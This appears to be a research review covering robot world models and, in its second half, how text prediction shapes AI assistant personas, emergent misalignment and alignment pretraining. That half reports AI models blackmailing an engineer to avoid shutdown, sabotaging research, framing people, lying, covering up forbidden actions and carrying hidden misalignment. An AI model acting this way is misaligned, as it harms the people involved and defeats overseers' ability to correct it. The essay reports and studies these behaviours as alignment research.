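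*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that records do not, in general, determine the effects of actions. It also constructs a family of environments in which one informative intervention can reveal the best policy but records cannot.

According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), recordings of skilled robot operators often cause problems because the operators choose actions that suit the scene. For example, an operator closes the gripper when it is around a cup, and the cup then rises. A model can predict the rise from the arm's position without using the command to close the gripper, so it may predict that the cup will rise even if the gripper stays open. The paper recommends collecting recordings of altered and failed actions, and testing models by changing one action while keeping the starting state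 the same.

A predictor that receives no actions averages over the actions people took in its data, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains. If half the operators push a cup to the left and half to the right, a planner can't use the predictor's forecast to determine which command leads to which result.

### Adding actions to a video model

V-JEPA 2 learned from video without action labels. Assran and colleagues then froze its encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the representation of the next frame from the earlier frames, the position of a robot's hand and the hand's next movement. The movements came from recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including failed attempts.

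Researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a system that had learned to imitate actions from more than a million robot recordings and then from the same collection as V-JEPA 2-AC.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) | Octo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move a held cup to a target | 75 | 15 |
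| Move a held box to a target | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts. People also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for picking and placing, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

The results show that a small amount of action data can make a passively trained encoder useful for control. They don't show that acting improves a representation, because the encoder stayed frozen, and Octo and Cosmos had learned from recorded actions too. The researchers had fine-tuned Cosmos, a video generator, on the same robot recordings. It never managed to pick up and place an object, but it was so slow that its planner considered only a tenth as many candidate actions at each step.

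Wang and colleagues surveyed 200 papers, mostly on models that accept actions or other controls as input, and concluded that such models may still violate physical laws.

### Whether predicting the next state is enough

LeWM, the small latent predictor for control tasks, trains its encoder and predictor together and gives the predictor the actions. Recorded actions can therefore shape the representation, but may not do so enough. When *MotionJEPA* (2026) decoded LeWM's representations into images, the images often showed the static background well but the moving objects only weakly.

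Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, found that probes could hardly tell from LeWM's representation which way a robot's gripper was turned. The correlation with the true angle was at most 0.11. Their own system, PSG-JEPA, keeps LeWM's network and adds two training tasks:

L = L_LeWM + 0.1(L_state + L_change)

For L_state, a small network estimates the robot's joint angles and the position of its hand and gripper from the representation of one frame. For L_change, another small network estimates how far each joint turned between two frames from their representations. Yan and colleagues used the change in angle instead of the commands because different commands can produce the same change. The robot's sensors provide the correct values, and the researchers discard both small networks after training.

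After five rounds of training for the planner, success on a simulated cube task was 95.0 per cent, against 80.7 per cent for LeWM. Without L_change it was 81.3 per cent, so nearly all of the gain depended on the changes in joint angle. On a real two-armed robot, average success over three tasks rose from 60.0 to 79.3 per cent. A probe could now read the gripper's rotation with a correlation of 0.98, but this is less impressive because training had supplied that information.

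PSG-JEPA and LeWM had the same recordings and actions, so PSG-JEPA's advantage came from information about the robot's body, not from extra freedom to act. This fits better with the claim that learners need to sense their own bodies than with the claim that they need to choose their actions.

*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem called causal dynamics information collapse, in which a model predicts nearly the same change for two actions that have different effects. The loss term that prevents ordinary collapse can't detect this, because it measures how the encoder's outputs vary across all inputs, regardless of the actions.

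Their remedy has two stages:

1. A small network has to work out which actions the robot took from the current representation and the change that followed. The encoder must therefore keep information about the effects of actions.
2. The researchers add noise to some of the current pictures and train the model to predict the same future as it would from a clean picture. The small network no longer changes, but its errors still count, so the model can't cope with the noise by discarding what it knows about actions.

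To test the result, they repeatedly returned a simulator to each of 100 states and carried out the same 12 action sequences from each one. This is the kind of intervention that film cannot provide. In a task with two rooms, the correlation between the predicted and the real differences among the outcomes rose from 0.35 for LeWM to 0.53. The table shows how often planning succeeded with clean pictures:

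| Model | Two rooms (%) | Pushing a block (%) | Reaching (%) | Moving a cube (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 88.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 73.2 |
| First stage only | 92.8 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 69.1 |
| Both stages | 93.2 | 96.0 | 85.2 | 78.2 |

Learning to recover the actions, when used alone, lowered the average score on three of the four tasks, although each drop is smaller than the variation between LeWM's own runs. The gains were much larger with altered pictures. When the colours were more saturated than in training, success at pushing a block was 62.0 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for LeWM. Some of this gain may come from training with noise, which LeWM did not have.

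### Prediction, reconstruction and traces of action

In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover a simulated robot's movements from the representations of several encoders. They scored the probes by R², where zero is no better than always guessing the average movement. They then fine-tuned copies of three encoders in different ways and tested them again.

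| Fine-tuning | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | Web-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Recover the action from two frames | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| The same, with actions shuffled | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Predict the next representation from the action | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.07 |

VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, did about as well as V-JEPA 2, despite the paper's subtitle, "Prediction over Reconstruction". The reconstruction models that failed, with R² values of −0.36 and −0.55, were built to compress single images. Web-DINO also learned from still images. The clearest difference in these results is therefore between encoders trained on video and those trained on stills.

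The results with shuffled actions show that the gain came from matching each movement with the right action, not just from more training. Predicting forward from the action made the movements harder to recover, even though the model received the correct actions. Yeom and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pixel predictor. They suggest that a model given the action separately has less need to record the action's effects in its representation of the picture.

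These scores come from only four tasks. On all 26 test tasks, the original V-JEPA 2 did no better than guessing the average, though correct actions still helped far more than shuffled ones. Better probe scores also did not clearly improve robot performance. A robot policy trained with the help of the fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time across a range of altered conditions, compared with 68.7 per cent for one trained without it.

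### A child's view of the world

Perhaps video models fall short on physics because internet clips are a poor substitute for what a child sees. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this in December 2025 by training a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras. Three children had worn the cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The researchers then ran the surprise test on IntPhys 2, where guessing scores 50 per cent:

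| Model | Training video | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50 |
| VideoMAE | the same collection | 53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | more than a million hours, mostly online | 52 |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. They suggest adding records of a child's movements, because children may learn physics by relating what they do to what they see.

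The experiment did not test that suggestion. It is also weak evidence about the children's video, because every model was close to guessing on the test, so the scores cannot show which training data are better. The 472 hours of video also amount to only about seven weeks of experience, at ten waking hours a day.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from 868 hours of similar video. Its model, BabyZWM, receives one frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the model uses the few patches from the second mainly to work out how things have moved.

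The researchers tested BabyZWM on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pulling away a support. It scored close to 100 per cent on most kinds of scene. So did the standard V-JEPA 2, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on the children's video did not. Whether the children's video was enough therefore depended on the training task. A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well as the full one.

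This test is much easier than IntPhys 2 because the model is shown where the hand ends up and doesn't have to remember hidden objects. But it shows that a passive learner can pick up some effects of pushing and lifting from video of people doing these things.

Aw and colleagues also use a kind of intervention after training. To find the outline of an object, they move one patch of it in the model's input and see which other parts the model moves with it. This shows what the model has learned, but it can't correct a mistake about causes. If a model had learned from the barometer film that a falling needle brings storms, lowering the needle in its input would make it predict a storm.

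### Learning from other agents' experiments

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but cannot reason about actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data can include other agents' experiments.

One agent learned purely by imitation from records of an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose connections changed from one episode to the next. The expert first altered each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. D never affected E in the training records but was a major influence on it in the tests. The agent carried out its own experiments, discovered the new connection and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's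 strategy better than they matched rules based on correlation. It had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables was not enough.

Explanations can also let agents distinguish causes that always occur together. In another experiment, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the records which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only shape went on to choose by shape when no single object differed in all three features.

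Lampinen and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could use four worked examples to learn how to run simple experiments and find out which feature mattered. It could do this even when that feature had never been the correct one in the examples, but only if the prompt included explanations or reasoning.

These results refute the general claim that a passive learner can't acquire a strategy for discovering causes. But the systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert's records contained complete, well-designed experiments, which most video lacks. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

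Video also rarely comes with a record of the actions in it, though a model can infer some of them. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, a 2026 paper from Meta, describes a model that infers actions, such as a person entering a room, from ordinary video and can transfer them to other scenes. With a small controller that translated known commands into the inferred actions, the model could plan about as well as models trained on recorded actions. But inferring what someone did doesn't reveal why, so an unrecorded reason for acting can still mislead the model.

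### Choosing one's own actions

If a robot chooses its own actions and a second copy of its network trains on the complete recordings, in the same order and with the same loss, the two networks will learn the same things. Choosing actions therefore helps learners of this kind only through the data it produces. That data can be better because the robot can try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know, and can act for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

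Some evidence suggests that well-chosen data help more than the same amount of ordinary data. In *RECALL* (2026), researchers gave a robot policy extra demonstrations that began in situations where it was uncertain. The policy then succeeded 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent after the same amount of data from ordinary starting positions and 59.8 per cent with no new data. The experiment tested a policy, which outputs actions, rather than a predictor.

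Two other studies tested whether choosing training data actively improves predictors. In *World Action Verifier* (2026), each method could add 100 new examples per round. One method chose examples where a general video model disagreed with the robot's own model. This favoured rare interactions with objects and helped the robot's model tell actions apart. In *OnlineWM* (2026), generated Minecraft-style videos followed commands more accurately when the training data was chosen actively than when it was sampled at random, but picture quality changed little.

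Selecting among existing recordings cannot show a model the results of actions that nobody tried. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a robot collects data through its own unsupervised play, so that the model can learn from actions that human demonstrations tend to leave out.

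## How predicting human text shapes a model's conduct

Developers can get a base language model, which has only learned to predict text, to answer a user by giving it the opening of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. The model predicts the assistant's next line, which the user receives as the answer. What the model has learned about how people and machines behave can therefore affect its conduct directly, whereas a video predictor needs a planner or controller before its predictions can move a robot. This difference makes language models the best systems for measuring goal alignment after training by prediction.

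### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop janus's idea of simulators into a theory of AI assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to their theory, a base model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and machines. Predicting what a jealous colleague in a story will do next, for example, requires some account of what he wants and believes. In post-training, developers train the model as an assistant, which selects and refines one of these personas. Users mostly interact with this persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

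The theory predicts that training on an answer to a question will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions secret. They could train it to say that it has no instructions, or that it can't discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

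Some of the evidence comes from odd things assistants write. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on its own MacBook. Developers have no reason to reward such claims, but a human character would make them. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a half-finished thought about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the reply shows that the model drew on such writing, not that it had such a goal.

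Training experiments provide stronger evidence. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without showing it any German answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. In 2025 Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activations with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing a model's activations toward the other end made it stop acting as an AI assistant. The same direction existed in the base models, before post-training.

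Assistants also make mistakes that no person would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of gibberish can make them ignore their safety training. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited ability to portray the character. In the same way, an author who thinks water boils at 50 °C will make even a brilliant fictional chemist say so. This explanation is plausible in each case, but it leaves the theory open to the complaint that Sun and Firestone made about predictive processing. If the theory attributes human-like behaviour to the persona and everything else to poor portrayal, little could count against it. Its predictions about training are easier to test, because they specify which changes to the data should matter.

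### Whether anything lies behind the character

The theory leaves open whether all of an assistant's agency belongs to the persona. By agency, Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about the future and choosing actions for their consequences. If the persona is the only source of it, developers can align the system by giving the persona safe intentions. They describe three possibilities:

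- **The shoggoth.** The network is like an alien creature wearing a mask. It has goals of its own, plays the Assistant because that serves them, and could stop.
- **The operating system.** The network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- **The router.** The network has acquired a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and this mechanism can serve an aim that none of the characters has.

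Marks and colleagues illustrate the router with a model that knows about the 2024 Olympics but learns in post-training to deny it. The network might learn to play Alice, a well-informed character who lies. Or it might switch to Bob, a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so a search for dishonest characters would find nothing, even though the system misleads the user.

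The observations so far don't settle the matter. When asked for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the code of a notebook file, much as a base model might. This counts against the strongest form of the shoggoth view, because a hidden agent with steady goals would presumably show some sign of them in such text.

A second experiment suggests the opposite. In the prompt, a user says they will flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will solve a probability problem, and if it lands tails, Claude will help poison a city's water. The prompt ends before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the prompt, the trained model generally favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The missing word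 was part of the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own turns. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or it may have learned to predict that events turn out as the Assistant prefers, or to give every character some of the Assistant's traits.

Marks and colleagues think that training tends to reuse what a network already has, and a base model already has mechanisms for imitating people with goals. But programs that mastered Go by reinforcement learning, without human games, acquired goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Longer post-training gives language models more opportunity to do the same. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, expresses confidence that the theory explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it is complete or will stay accurate. Marks and colleagues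 did not notice the theory becoming less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is only their impression.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in the training text, stories about murderous computers could make it behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

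The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as menacing, about 9 per cent of the total, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training. The invented documents included news reports, research papers and science fiction in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

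The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and recorded which action it chose. They used both orders of the options and several wordings. For 2,671 questions, the invented documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

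| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, matching documents (%) | Misaligned choices, no matching documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it, whereas the model trained on filtered data had read almost nothing about such decisions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Filtering out ordinary writing about AI helped, but adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others.

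The models chose between two written options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. An average of 45 per cent does not show whether a model answered almost at random or had firm preferences that split almost evenly. The fall to 6 per cent on questions without matching documents rules out simple memorising. But a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the questions, and the aligned options may share a style that the trained model learned to recognise. The models tested were also too weak to carry out a long deception or act as agents, so the test could measure only which action they predicted an AI assistant would take.

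The researchers then gave all four models the same assistant training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained earlier on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one whose earlier training included text about aligned AI. The earlier training therefore still affected the models' behaviour after substantial further training.

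The model trained on text about misaligned AI was the worst before assistant training. Afterwards, it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data, with or without the prompt, so a developer comparing the two base models' scores would have expected the wrong one to do better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

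Whether the training data included the documents mattered more than when the model was trained on them. After assistant training, a model that had been trained on half a billion tokens about aligned AI in the last 1 per cent of its base training was only 2 points worse than one that had been trained on about ten times as many throughout. Developers could therefore apply the method to an existing base model.

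Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. The average score across seven tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the documents appeared throughout training, but scores fell by 11 points on both the simple science test and the physical common sense test. Adding the documents late in training reduced the average by only 2 points. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

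### Bad code and bad character

A small amount of bad training can also affect a model's behavior far outside the training task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

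A learned persona would explain both results. Suppose a model is unsure which of three programmers the Assistant is. The skilled and honest one writes insecure code unasked 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 30 per cent and the malicious one 60 per cent. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Programmer | Before training (%) | After one insecure answer (%) | After five (%) | After five that the user asked for (%) |
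|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest | 90 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Careless | 8 | 53 | 11 | 8 |
| Malicious | 2 | 27 | 89 | 2 |

A malicious programmer might also want to hurt people, so a model that came to play one would behave badly in other conversations. The last column assumes that all three would write insecure code equally often on request, so the answers are no evidence of character. Developers use this in a remedy called inoculation prompting, where they change the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

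In this example, the effect of fine-tuning also depends heavily on what the model has already learned about people. If careless programmers wrote insecure code as often as malicious ones, the model would mostly learn to act like a careless one. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of such characters, because post-training also creates some representations that the base model lacked.

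Earlier training on text about aligned AI did not protect Tice and colleagues' models from emergent misalignment. One possible reason, illustrated by the table, is that a better starting character can delay misalignment without preventing it. If the probability of the malicious programmer started at 0.2 per cent instead of 2, it would still reach 44 per cent after five insecure answers and 96 per cent after ten.

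### Finding the persona inside the network

Researchers have since looked for these personas in models' internal activations. In 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active when the model developed emergent misalignment. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when the team strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it.

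*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the effect to a few directions that a model already had before fine-tuning, and that four unrelated subjects shared. To remove such directions, a program changes the model's internal numbers h to

h′ = h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If the only direction were (1, 0), for example, the numbers (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never received the bad training raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

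Two attempts to act on the network's weights instead had little effect. Removing the directions from the training updates left broad misalignment at 26.6 per cent, and editing the weights after training did not remove it either. The misalignment seems to depend on whether the persona can be active while the network learns. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misalignment worse. This fits the persona explanation, since bad answers about both medicine and programming are better evidence of a bad character than bad answers about only one.

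Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four openly available models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for being an assistant. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

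However, fine-tuning a model on questions and answers that an AI had written from those stories reliably made it misaligned, while fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not. This suggests that a model can be trained on stories about a villain without its Assistant becoming one, and that the change comes from examples in which the Assistant answers as a villain would. Tice and colleagues' documents described how AI systems behave, so they could affect the Assistant without such examples.

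*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad fine-tuning can also damage the model's whole range of characters, so that it portrays them less richly and distinctly. If so, steering the model back to a better character might not fully repair the damage. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes another account of the mechanism, from Anna Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn general misalignment because training reaches it more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. This is compatible with the persona account, since a network that already represents a villain may need only a small change to start playing one.

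### How far later training can correct what prediction taught

Anthropic saw this problem in its own products. In a test set at a fictional company, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails about the engineer's affair. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the main cause was that nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, so the models fell back on what they had learned from text. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude, which supports this explanation.

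They tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4 with several kinds of example. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 15 |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning in the answers | 3 |
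| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1 |

The advice was the smallest collection, at 3 million tokens, and the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma rather than the AI. Its quality depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

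A good score on the test did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on situations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, while the advice improved results on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

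Kutasov and colleagues also went back to prediction, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, the way a base model learns from web pages. Together, these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behaviour. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so they had not fully taken on the character.

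Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training on such documents can change what a model learns from later alignment training. Two models received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. The examples in alignment training can fit more than one set of values, and the earlier documents affect which set a model learns from them.

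Some of the bad behaviour that survives post-training comes from text written by other models rather than by people. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied blackmail in a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning. They traced most of it to the teacher model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the blackmail, while leaving those prompts out did not. Learning from example answers is a form of text prediction, so a model can acquire conduct from other models in much the same way as from people.

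Later training can also hide a problem without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on models with emergent misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad training data. Inoculation prompting could leave the same kind of hidden misalignment.

In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey, who also co-wrote the paper on persona selection, argues that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to understand such behaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will affect alignment. Seven months before the update, Kutasov and colleagues had reported that their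 methods carried over to the situations they tested. But they warned that they could not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Models that learn from video

None of these experiments used a model trained on video or robot recordings, and there may not yet be a controlled test like that of Tice and colleagues for such a model. Researchers could train several copies of a video model on the same footage, add films of robots obeying a command to stop for some copies and ignoring it for others, and then give every copy the same robot training. They would have to compare what the robots did, since the models could not choose between written options.

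The results for text might not apply to other kinds of models. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 plans towards a picture of the goal, so it has no character for later training to select. A robot policy that imitates recordings of people is more like a language model, because it could copy its operators' habits, good or bad. Marks and colleagues' argument also depends on assistant training rewarding behaviour that a character in a text might show. They expect personas to matter less if developers train AI systems for settings unlike anything in human writing, such as reading industrial sensors or operating machinery in hundreds of factories.
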